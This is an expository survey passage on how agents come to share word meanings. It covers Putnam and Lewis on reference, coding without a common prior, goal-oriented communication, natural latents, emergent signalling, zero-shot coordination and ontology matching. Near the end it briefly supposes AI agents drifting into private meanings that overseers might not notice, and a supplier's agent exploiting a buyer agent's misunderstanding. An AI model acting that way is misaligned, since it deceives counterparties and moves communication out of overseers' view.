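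Hilary Putnam's permutation argument reaches a similar conclusion more mechanically. Suppose "Aqua" names the still water and "cheap" applies only to the still water, so "Aqua is cheap" is true. If we reinterpret both words so that "Aqua" names the sparkling water and "cheap" applies only to the sparkling water, the sentence is still true. In general, let f be any one-to-one rearrangement of the objects under discussion. If a name referred to x, let it now refer to f(x), and if a predicate applied to x, let it now apply to f(x). Every sentence keeps its truth value, although most of the words may have changed their referents.

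Williams (2007) treats this argument as a threat to interpretationism, roughly the view that words mean whatever the best overall interpretation of their users assigns to them. If countless interpretations fit equally well, there is no fact about what any single word refers to. Putnam also drew a stronger conclusion, that our total theory of the world could hardly turn out false. Lewis (1984) summarised the reasoning in *Putnam's Paradox* by saying that the world "will afford some scheme of reference that makes us come out right". Lewis thought this incredible and looked for the faulty step.

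He replied that an interpretation should be judged by the naturalness of the properties it assigns to words, as well as by its fit with usage. More natural properties are more eligible to be what a word means. "Tiger" means tiger rather than "animal that looks like a tiger from a distance" because the first property is more natural. The reinterpreted "cheap" would be less eligible for the same reason, since it applies to whatever trades places with a cheap product.

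Tim Button and Jared Warren object that even if nature has such privileged divisions, it is unclear how creatures like us could have learned where they are. The blog post *access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017) defends a version of Lewis's view but takes this challenge seriously. Williams raises a different problem. He reads eligibility as a kind of simplicity and describes conditions under which the simplest interpretation is wrong. If defining "tiger" in terms of fundamental physics takes a very long formula, an interpretation on which all our words are about numbers might be simpler. Defenders of Lewis answer that a fair comparison has to define both interpretations in the same fundamental terms.

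*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) considers one alternative, "parochial" eligibility, which measures simplicity by the interpreters' own concepts instead of by the divisions in nature. That would make the standard easier to know, but two agents with different concepts could then apply different standards. Scholars also dispute what Lewis was trying to do. *Lewis on magnetism* (Schwarz 2019) argues that he was trying to refute the claim that our total theory can't be false, and was not concerned with the reference of individual words.

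If two firms' agents used words whose meanings differed only by a permutation like Putnam's, every order, invoice and delivery would still match, so the firms could ignore the difference. The disagreement over "case", however, would show up when someone counted the bottles. A more practical worry is that agents have only a finite record of past use. Saul Kripke's invented operation "quus" gives the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Someone who had only added numbers below 57 could have meant either. Two agents could likewise fill a thousand water orders without a problem and then find, on their first order of juice, that they had always meant different things by "case".

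### A shared dictionary but different priors

Most agents do share a language, and with it a rough idea of what each expression could mean, but they may still disagree about which meaning is likely. Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) ask in *Compression without a common prior* how much longer messages must be to allow for this disagreement.

If both agents had exactly the same prior, the sender could say "3" to convey the third most likely message. This is about as short as communication can be, but even a slight difference in priors could make the receiver misinterpret every message. For example, if the sender's third most likely message is the receiver's fourth, the receiver gets the wrong one.

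Let p(m) be the probability that the sender gives to message m, and q(m) the probability that the receiver gives it. The priors p and q are α-close if p(m) ≤ αq(m) and q(m) ≤ αp(m) for every message m. With α = 2, for example, neither agent considers any message more than twice as likely as the other does. The sender knows p and α but not q.

1. The agents start with a shared random dictionary. For every message and every length, it contains a random string of that many bits. Many messages share the same short string, so short strings are ambiguous.
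2. To send m, the sender looks up its one-bit string and finds the other messages that share it. If m is more than α² times as probable as each of these rivals, the sender uses that string. Otherwise it tries the two-bit string, then the three-bit string, and so on.
3. The receiver finds all the messages that share the string it received and chooses the one it considers most probable.

The receiver always chooses correctly because, for any rival m′, q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > αp(m′) ≥ q(m′). One factor of α allows for a receiver that finds the intended message less likely than the sender does, and the other for a receiver that finds the rival more likely than the sender does.

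The sender can use the same rule to decide when a word like "case" is safe. Suppose the sender gives the 24-bottle reading a probability of 0.6 and the 12-bottle reading 0.1, a ratio of 6. If α is 2, the ratio must be above 4, so "case" is enough, because a receiver with an α-close prior would give the 24-bottle reading at least 0.3 and the other at most 0.2. If α is 16, the ratio must be above 256, so the sender should write "24-bottle case".

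The expected length depends on s, the number of rivals that could make a longer string necessary. Each has a probability of at least p(m)/α², and probabilities sum to 1, so s is less than α²/p(m). A random string of i bits matches any given rival's string with probability 2⁻ⁱ, so a length of about lg s bits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2, usually comes close to ruling out all the rivals. Each further bit halves the remaining risk. Lengths must be whole numbers, so rounding lg s up adds some amount δ. The expected length is then at most lg s + δ + 2^(1−δ). Since δ + 2^(1−δ) never exceeds 2 when δ is between 0 and 1, the expected length is less than lg(1/p(m)) + 2 lg α + 2.

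Averaging over all messages gives the published bound of H(p) + 2 lg α + 2 bits. H(p) is the entropy of the sender's prior, which is roughly the average length needed when both agents have the same prior. The scheme adds at most 4 bits to the entropy when α = 2 and at most 10 when α = 16, since each doubling of α raises the bound by 2 bits.

Ambiguity keeps the messages short. Juba and colleagues prove that if every string had only one meaning across all contexts, a code for a million messages would need about 19 bits for at least one of them, even when both agents were certain that message was coming.

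They left open whether a better scheme could cut the 2 lg α to lg α. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, proved that no scheme can if the receiver must never make a mistake, and that 2 lg α is then optimal up to much smaller terms. In their hard case, the sender has about α² possible messages and the receiver has narrowed them down to about α, but the sender doesn't know which. Any two messages might both remain, so each needs its own string, and telling α² messages apart takes about 2 lg α bits.

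If the receiver may err with probability ε, H(p) + lg α + lg(1/ε) + 1 bits are enough. With α = 1,024 and a 1 percent error rate, this adds about 17.6 bits to the entropy, compared with 22 for the error-free scheme. With α = 16 it adds about 11.6, and the error-free scheme is shorter. If the receiver can tell the sender when to stop, the number of extra bits falls further, to roughly the relative entropy of the two priors, which is never more than lg α.

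These results concern message length, and Braverman and Juba describe the known schemes as computationally prohibitive, because the receiver may have to examine a huge number of possible messages. The schemes also depend on the shared dictionary. Juba and Kalai's group show that two random numbers are enough to generate one, but only if the agents already number the possible messages in the same way. If message 7 is "100 cases of 24" on one list and "100 cases of 12" on the other, the receiver will decode the 7 correctly but send the wrong number of bottles. The priors must also give some probability to the same messages, because no value of α is large enough if one agent considers a message possible and the other gives it zero probability.

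The sender has to know α as well. Juba and colleagues suggest starting with a small value and retrying with a larger one if the message fails. Two agents could do something similar by starting with "case" and spelling out the number if necessary, but they would need some way to tell that the first attempt failed.

### Trying and checking

A test of whether a conversation achieved its goal can be enough for communication, even without a common language. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagine Alice, an extraterrestrial, contacting Bob by radio. They point out that if Alice had swapped "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise", and similar pairs throughout, she and Bob could still have a conversation that made perfect sense to both. They therefore judge the conversation by whether Bob gets what he wants from it, rather than by whether he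 and Alice mean the same things.

In their first result, Bob wants to solve a hard computational problem and Alice can help, but only in her own language. Bob tries different interpretations of what she says, asking her to prove her answer under each one and moving on if the proof fails. This works for problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For problems outside PSPACE, Bob can't check the answers well enough, and some Alice who would help someone else will mislead him.

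*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extends this to goals of any kind. A user wants to achieve something with the help of a server, and an imaginary referee decides whether the user has succeeded. The user can't see the referee's verdict, so it needs a substitute, called sensing. Sensing is safe if the user gets a negative signal whenever it is making no progress, perhaps after a delay. It is viable if, with a suitable server, the user keeps getting a positive signal.

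Goldreich and colleagues prove that a single universal strategy works with every server in a class if, for each server, some strategy achieves the goal with safe sensing and positive signals throughout. The universal strategy tries every possible strategy in turn and abandons each one when the signal turns negative.

The buyer's agent in the bottle negotiation would have safe sensing if it counted the delivered bottles, but not if it only checked the supplier's confirmation, which reads the same for either case size. An agent that counts could try "100 cases", receive 1,200 bottles, and order 200 cases next time. The theorem allows such mistakes because it covers goals that the user pursues repeatedly, where a limited number of failures is acceptable. A buyer that places only one order has to know before committing whether the order will succeed. For such one-shot goals, Goldreich and colleagues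 prove that sensing is necessary as well as sufficient.

The main drawback of the universal strategy is the number of failed attempts it can require. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret 20-bit password. There are about a million possible passwords, so after half a million attempts a user with no other information still has at least an even chance of having missed the right one. For at least one password, the user will therefore make an average of at least 262,000 wrong attempts. Each extra bit doubles this number. No strategy can avoid this, because the server's silence after a wrong password reveals nothing about the right one. Goldreich and colleagues present the universal strategy as a proof of what is possible, not as a recommendation to build it.

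Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, reply that most servers aren't designed to keep users out. Some printers require every file to start with "%!PS-Adobe", which is formally a password, but one that a well-informed user would try early. Juba and Sudan represent the server's design by a probability distribution over the users it is meant to serve, and the user's expectations by another distribution over users. The user's running time is then polynomial in the server's efficiency measure divided by the overlap between the two distributions. An unsure user can divide its probability equally between two ideas of what a natural protocol looks like, and it loses only a constant factor in speed compared with having picked the right one.

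This makes universal communication more relevant to language models, which can draw on a lot of shared text to guess what a partner expects. But shared expectations only shorten the search. An agent still needs to sense failure, and expecting a case to hold 24 bottles could stop it from counting them.

### Natural latents

Two agents can use universal communication to get the right bottles delivered without sharing any concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when an agent can be sure that one of its concepts will translate into another agent's model of the world. They start from Quine's point that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures.

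Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and their models make the same predictions about both. Each model also contains latent variables, or latents, which are quantities that the agent infers instead of observing directly. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), where Λ is the latent.
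- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two cases from a supplier that packs the same number of bottles in every case, either 12 or 24, and nothing else connects the two. The supplier's case size is then a natural latent. Opening either case reveals it, and once an agent knows the case size, the agent learns nothing more about one case by opening the other.

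Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, because nothing else in his model connects them. Alice's latent is part of what they have in common, because it can be read from either observable. Bob's latent must therefore include the information in Alice's, though it may contain more detail. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

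They also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This answers part of the access objection to Lewis. Alice doesn't need to know where nature's divisions lie or see inside Bob's model, because she can test both conditions in her own model. But she has to assume that Bob's predictions match hers and that his latent fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂.

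Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem tolerates small errors. In one worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is almost fair, the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and on average seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing.

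Real data can violate these conditions. Suppose one bottle in ten from a substandard batch has a visible flaw. Redundancy then fails because most single bottles reveal little about whether their batch is substandard. Treating two lots of 500 bottles as X₁ and X₂ would largely solve this, and Wentworth and Lorell recommend similar grouping for repeated rolls of a die. Mediation would fail if two cases packed on the same morning shared a misprinted label, because case size wouldn't explain that similarity.

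Grouping isn't always possible. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be calculated from either one. The heights of two brothers don't meet this condition, because neither height alone reveals the inheritance and upbringing behind their correlation.

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply if different data leads one to expect 24 bottles in the next case and the other to expect 12. These agents could still share natural latents for other things, because the theorem only requires them to agree about the particular X₁ and X₂ in question. They also have to divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, which is harder to check for two language models than for two boxes. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that separately trained networks develop similar internal representations, but that similarity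 doesn't establish mediation or redundancy.

Two agents that share a natural latent still have to work out which of the other's words refers to it. If the latent has three possible values, three words can be paired with them in six ways, so the agents face the same problem as in Lewis's game.

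## Simulations of agents that invent their own signals

Lewis's signalling game has perfect codes, but two learners may not find one. Since about 2016, researchers have tested whether they do, using pairs of neural networks that start without any language. Most of these experiments use referential games, in which a sender describes a target and a receiver must pick it out from a set. The networks are very simple compared with a language model, and their signals mean nothing before training.

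### How a pair learns to communicate

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes an early experiment that used photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. An image-recognition network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and the agents saw only these numbers. Each round of training had five steps.

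1. The program draws photographs of two different kinds of object and marks one as the target.
2. The sender receives both photographs, always with the target first. It assigns a probability to each symbol in a vocabulary of 10 or 100, then draws one symbol at random with those probabilities and sends it.
3. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order. It calculates how well the symbol fits each photograph and picks one, again with some randomness.
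4. Both agents score 1 if the receiver picked the target, and 0 otherwise.
5. Each agent adjusts its own parameters so that choices that scored become more likely.

The last step is hard because neural networks usually learn by tracing an error back through every calculation that led to it, which only works if small changes in the parameters cause small changes in the output. The sender's output doesn't change gradually, since it either sends symbol 7 or doesn't. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore used a standard method called Reinforce, which adjusts the symbols' probabilities instead. Let p(s) be the probability of sending symbol s, and R(s) the average score when the sender sends it. Training aims to increase Σ p(s)R(s). The gradient of this sum, which is the direction to change the parameters in, is the average of R(s)∇log p(s). The sender can therefore estimate the gradient from a single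 round by multiplying its score by the direction that would make the symbol it just sent more likely.

Suppose the sender gives symbols A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and sends B. If the receiver picks the target, the sender raises B's score, the number that determines its probability, by an amount proportional to 0.7, and lowers the scores for A and C by amounts proportional to 0.5 and 0.2. In the simplest version, nothing changes if the receiver picks the wrong photograph. The first successes are luck, but once a symbol goes with one kind of picture slightly more often than chance, further successes tend to strengthen the link in both agents.

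After 50,000 training steps, every pair succeeded in at least 99 percent of test rounds, although its two agents shared no parameters and the symbols had no preassigned meanings.

### What the symbols meant

One type of sender used only two of its 100 symbols, roughly for living and non-living things. Two symbols can be enough when the receiver only has to choose between two photographs. Another type, built to compare the two photographs feature by feature, used up to 58 symbols. To test whether these symbols stood for concepts, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by symbol and measured the share that belonged to the most common category in their group, such as mammals or weapons. The share was 46 percent, compared with about 19 percent by chance. It rose slightly for one comparable sender when the two agents saw different photographs of the same kind of thing, such as a Chihuahua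 and a Boston terrier. The researchers took this as tentative evidence that the symbols had conceptual meanings.

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) later showed that they probably didn't. Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated both games and measured how similar every pair of pictures was in each agent's network. In the game with identical photographs, the sender's similarities correlated almost perfectly with the receiver's (0.98), but only weakly with those of the image-recognition network (0.33). For example, the image-recognition network gave two avocados a similarity of 0.82, while the sender gave them −0.27. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 in the image-recognition network to 0.94 in the sender.

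Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on identical photographs still succeeded 95 percent of the time, and agents trained on different photographs 87 percent. Switching which input was the target changed the sender's preferred symbol for more than 99 percent of the noise pairs. The symbols therefore seem to work more like "the one with more of this" than like "beaver". A receiver with the same two inputs can use such a comparison, but an outsider would learn very little from it about what was in the picture.

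Pairs of agents that hold a dialogue can have the same problem. According to *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), agents earn near-perfect rewards with most of the languages they invent, but these languages are "decidedly not interpretable or compositional". In a compositional language, the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its parts, which would make the language easier for an outsider to learn.

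### Success without shared interpretation

Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents at least represented the pictures nearly the same way as each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) tested whether partners who always succeed must also interpret their signals the same way.

In their game, a light is red or green, and the right response is to open a switch for one colour and close it for the other. The sender sees the light and sends a signal. The receiver is in a separate room and sees only the signal before choosing an action. Both then learn whether they scored 1 or −1. Neither knows beforehand which action suits which colour, and the sender never sees what the receiver did. Agents play both roles and keep separate records of what has worked when sending and when receiving.

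Suppose opening the switch is right for red, and Alice and Bob have learned the following habits.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Sends when the light is red | A | B |
| Sends when the light is green | B | A |
| On receiving A | closes | opens |
| On receiving B | opens | closes |

The two agents score every time, whoever is sending. But if Alice received her own signal for red, she would wrongly close the switch. Kondylidis and colleagues call it a successful misunderstanding when the agents score but the receiver acts differently from how the sender would have acted on the same signal. Across 1,000 runs, pairs reached an average reward of 1.00 after 10,000 rounds, but the receiver did what the sender would have done only 49 percent of the time. In about 40 percent of runs the receiver nearly always did what the sender would have done, and in another 40 percent it almost never did.

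Bob can be said to understand Alice, since he opens the switch whenever she sees red. In Lewis's terms, they have two signalling systems, one for each direction. But the mismatch can still mislead them. If Alice assumes that Bob reads A as she does, she will conclude from their success that closing the switch is right for red, and she will fail when she has to act on the light herself. A newcomer would also have trouble, because A means red from Alice and green from Bob. When a third agent joined the trained pairs, the average reward was only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds, or one failure in ten.

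Three agents that all interacted with each other from the start mostly avoided the problem. They reached an average reward of 0.99 and did what the sender would have done 98 percent of the time. Their reward was also 0.99 at the end of the second phase, after a fourth agent had joined. Adding Carol to the example shows why a third agent helps. Carol reads everyone's signals in the same way, so Alice and Bob must use the same signal for red for her to understand both. Alice must also read Bob's signals correctly, and since his signals now match hers, she would read her own correctly too.

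This reasoning fails if Alice and Bob only ever interact with Carol. She still forces them to send signals the same way as each other and to read signals the same way, but their sending need not match their reading. Kondylidis and colleagues also simulated this case. The three agents reached a reward of 0.99, but their actions matched what the sender would have done only half the time. When Alice and Bob's counterparts were allowed to interact with each other, the average reward dropped to 0.69 and had barely recovered 10,000 rounds later. A version with four agents in two groups ended at 0.68, so adding more agents doesn't help unless they can all interact.

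Kondylidis and colleagues suggest that two agents that need a shared code should learn it with a third agent, which can then leave. That would be awkward in commerce, where a supplier's agent may deal with hundreds of buyers' agents that never deal with each other.

### Agents trained apart

Zero-shot coordination is harder than joining a group and learning from its members, because an agent must succeed with a separately trained partner at their first meeting. Researchers measure it by comparing self-play, in which an agent plays with its own copy or training partner, with cross-play, in which it plays with an agent from another training run. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn in pairs to avoid collisions by swerving. Some pairs learn to swerve left and others right. Robots from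 the same pair avoid each other, but robots from different pairs crash half the time.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. They score 1.0 if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. The players can't communicate, and the levers have no shared labels, so they can't both decide to pull "the first one".

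Agents trained together settle on one of the nine levers worth 1.0 and get that reward every time. But nothing distinguishes that lever from the other eight, so an agent from another training run will have chosen the same one only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, and if both agents choose it for that reason, they get 0.9 at their first meeting. It would be the better choice even if its reward were only 0.12. Choosing it only some of the time lowers the average. If each agent pulls it with probability p and otherwise picks among the nine at random, the average reward is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is 0.25 at p = ½ and highest at p = 1.

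Self-play won't find this solution, because the training partner always matches the agent's choice of a better lever. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, prevents this matching during training by using symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any rearrangement of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the average reward when the players follow strategies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

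The program gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every game. If an agent always pulls its own lever 3, its partner's lever 3 is a different lever eight times out of nine. The odd lever is the same for both agents under every relabelling, so they learn to pull it.

Hu and colleagues also tried Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints about colour and rank to help each other play them in the right order. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with separately trained agents. In one pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

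Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so Other-Play shuffled the colours separately for each agent. This raised the average cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Training agents to predict which of their cards were playable also helped. These agents averaged 17.65 in cross-play without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75, and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so doing well with such similar partners is weak evidence that an agent will do well with unfamiliar ones.

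### Limits of the symmetry argument

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries before training starts. *OvercookedV2* (2025) applies it to a cooking game and notes that the symmetries there depend on the kitchen's layout. Nobody has such a list for a price negotiation. Other-Play also removes only the conventions that its relabelling disrupts. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't disrupt that convention.

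Other-Play also requires both agents to use it. An Other-Play agent that meets a self-play agent in the lever game will earn nothing, because the self-play agent never pulls the odd lever. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to pick at random among the other nine levers. An agent therefore has to know how its partner was trained before it can choose the best lever.

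Even two agents trained with Other-Play can fail to coordinate. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game with two identical levers and two rounds, in which a match scores 1, a mismatch scores −1, and each player sees the other's first choice. The players have to guess in the first round, so they score 0 on average. If they happen to match, they can either both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan scores 1 in the second round. If they don't match, they guess again. Both plans therefore average 0.5 over the two rounds, so Other-Play training can produce either one. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and they average −0.5 over the two rounds.

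Treutlein and colleagues solve this by having each developer train several agents and keep the one that ranks highest on a scoring function they all agreed on. In their experiments, this brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical best. But the scoring function can be arbitrary, so agreeing on one is itself a convention, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without conventions. They think a shared preference for simplicity might sometimes be enough, and might favour repeating over switching.

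Different developers would also write their own versions of an algorithm. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by training 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in network design and training settings, then dropping 11 that played badly even with their own partners. On Yokai, a game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, the remaining agents averaged 4.89 with agents of the same version and 4.85 with agents of other versions. This is encouraging for Other-Play, but one team chose all the variations and tested them on only one game.

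### Signals that aren't interchangeable

When symbols take no effort to send and every message is equally common, no code is better than another, just as none of the nine equal levers is better than the rest. Differences in effort and frequency can give agents a reason to prefer one code. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), agents signal by moving simulated limbs. Some movements take more energy than others, and the agents need to send some messages more often.

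Suppose still, sparkling and flavoured water make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of orders, and three gestures take 1, 2 and 3 units of energy. The code that uses the least energy pairs the easiest gesture with still water and the hardest with flavoured, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 units. Every other pairing uses more, so two agents that had never met could work out the same code. They would need roughly the same idea of how common each order is. If still and sparkling water were equally popular, two codes would tie and the agents would have to guess between them. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) presents a method that discovers symmetries through learning, so agents may not need to be given a list of them.

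Resemblance can also make one signal better than another. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) had agents communicate by sketching. The sender sees a picture and draws 20 straight strokes. From ten pictures, the receiver must then choose the one that shows a different example of the same thing, such as another handwritten 7. Moving a stroke slightly changes the sketch only slightly, so errors can be traced back through the drawing to the sender, which isn't possible with a discrete symbol.

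Kim trained separate groups of agents, 16 of each size, and then tested whether members of one group could read another group's sketches. Training stopped once members of a group understood each other's sketches 95 percent of the time for handwritten digits, or 60 percent for small photographs of animals and vehicles. Guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time.

| Pictures | Agents per group | Success with strangers |
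|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 (practising with itself) | 22.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 89.8% |
| Small photographs | 1 (practising with itself) | 15.7% |
| Small photographs | 64 | 46.0% |

An agent with many partners can't rely on one partner's quirks. Sketches from larger groups also looked more like reference drawings made purely to resemble the pictures, and agents whose sketches were closer to these drawings did better with strangers. This fits Kim's explanation that large groups fall back on resemblance. But the correlations between success with strangers and distance from the reference drawings (−0.50 to −0.74) combine agents from groups of every size, so something else about large groups could account for part of them. The sketches also still looked highly abstract to humans.

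Success with strangers rose far more slowly with group size when a single receiver dealt with many senders, or a single sender with many receivers. Kim suggests that the other agents all adapted to the quirks of that single agent. Kondylidis and colleagues' restricted trio had a similar weakness, although its code failed within the group.

Training in groups doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi and didn't get good cross-play. They later decided that this was unsurprising, because the same approach would fail in the lever game. A group of any size can settle on any of the nine equal levers, and another group will probably settle on a different one. Kim's groups could rely on resemblance. They also learned from the same collections of pictures, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the groups had seen different digits.

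### Varied tasks instead of varied partners

Training hundreds of agents takes a lot of computation. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained each agent only with a copy of itself, but kept changing the task (*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*).

In Jha and colleagues' simplest game, two players on a grid must go to different green squares. Agents that always train on the same grid can learn "red goes up and blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. The researchers moved the players and squares at random before each game, so no fixed route would work. On a grid they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931 with partners from other training runs, while a perfect player would score 0.955.

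They then generated a huge variety of kitchens for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained on a single kitchen scored nothing with new partners, even if their training had included varied or unpredictable partners. Agents trained on many kitchens did much better. They also had the highest average cross-play score on five standard kitchens, even though only the other agents had trained on those. Extra training on one of these five kitchens improved their results there but made them worse on new ones.

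Eighty people also played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained on many kitchens scored higher with people than those trained with a population of partners, but lower than agents trained on those two kitchens with E3T, a leading method. People still rated them as better partners than the E3T agents, and bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that avoiding collisions is a general habit that helps in almost any kitchen.

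Varied tasks can discourage private conventions about who goes where in this game. But the cooks can watch each other and don't need to send messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether varied tasks would also discourage private meanings of words. A buyer's agent could practise on thousands of different orders with its own copy and never meet a partner that packs 12 bottles to a case.

### Agents that start from natural language

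Language models start out sharing most of their vocabulary, so the very low cross-play scores of agents trained from scratch are more relevant to labels a pair makes up than to ordinary words. Developers also usually want to be able to read what their models write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls invented codes "typically undesirable" in systems built from language models.

Lazaridou and colleagues trained a sender to play the referential game half the time and to learn the usual names of 100 kinds of object the other half. When the target was one of these objects, the sender used its correct name 47 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance. They then trained a sender in the same way but had it play with pictures that mostly showed things outside those 100 kinds. People who saw a pair of these pictures and the sender's word chose the right picture 68 percent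 of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For example, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose the right picture.

Some knowledge of English clearly helped strangers to understand the sender. But "dolphin" had acquired a use that a dictionary wouldn't list, and the sender's training partner understood it perfectly. The same could happen if a firm trains a language model further by rewarding it for completing tasks with one regular partner. Its messages would still look like English, so the change might be harder to notice than an invented code.

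Most of these methods also rely on conditions that negotiating agents may not meet. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) points out that even work on zero-shot coordination assumes shared actions and rewards and does not settle how different models will cooperate in ordinary language. In all the games above, both players want the receiver to interpret the signal correctly. But a supplier might earn more if the buyer's agent misunderstood "case", and would then have no reason to correct the misunderstanding.

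The tests are easier to reuse than the training methods. A developer who tests an agent only with copies of itself is measuring self-play, and the agent may score perfectly but fail with another firm's agent. Kondylidis and colleagues compare what the receiver does with what the sender would have done, and this test also works when agents use words. Before the order for 100 cases goes out, someone could ask both agents how many bottles they would pack to fill it and compare the answers.

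## Tests of methods for matching vocabularies and ontologies

Unlike neural agents that invent their own signals, firms usually have something close to a dictionary. A company's catalogue or order system is built on an ontology, an explicit list of the kinds of things the system covers and the relations between them, such as still water being a kind of bottled water. A program called a matcher can compare two firms' ontologies before their agents exchange any messages.

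### How a matcher works

A matcher produces an ontology alignment, a set of correspondences of the form (e₁, e₂, r, c). Here e₁ and e₂ are terms, one from each ontology, r is the relation between them, and c is the matcher's confidence, from 0 to 1. The relation is usually equivalence (≡), but e₁ can also be narrower (⊑) or broader (⊒) than e₂, or merely overlap with it. For instance, a matcher might output (sparkling water, carbonated water, ≡, 0.91).

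Comparing every term in one ontology with every term in the other can take too long. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which has run contests for matchers since 2004, has a test with 3,304 terms for human anatomy and 2,744 for mouse anatomy, or about nine million possible pairs. Matchers for large ontologies therefore begin by retrieving a few candidates for each term. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) reports that Agent-OM, a matcher built on language models, keeps at most three.

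The matcher then compares the candidates. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), a study of how to compare formal versions of laws, lists the evidence that an ontology offers: the names of its terms, their place in the hierarchy, the individual things filed under them, and logical rules. Agent-OM searches once by name, once by written description, and once by hierarchy and logic. It gives a candidate more points the higher it ranks in each search, then adds up the points. Averaging the similarity scores instead would heavily penalise a term with no recorded place in the hierarchy. Agent-OM also checks its matches in both directions to remove any that the language model made up.

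After comparing terms, a matcher selects which pairs to keep, and this selection can matter more than the comparison. *Open Ontologies* (2026) describes a matcher that gives each term at most one partner and keeps the pairing stable, meaning that no two terms would both score higher with each other than with their assigned partners. Selecting pairs this way raised its F1 on the anatomy test from 0.182 to 0.832. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a matcher adds wrong correspondences or misses right ones. Changing the weight given to each kind of evidence moved F1 by less than 0.004, but the anatomy ontologies offer little structural evidence to weigh. The same method scored 0.438 on a set of ontologies about organising conferences.

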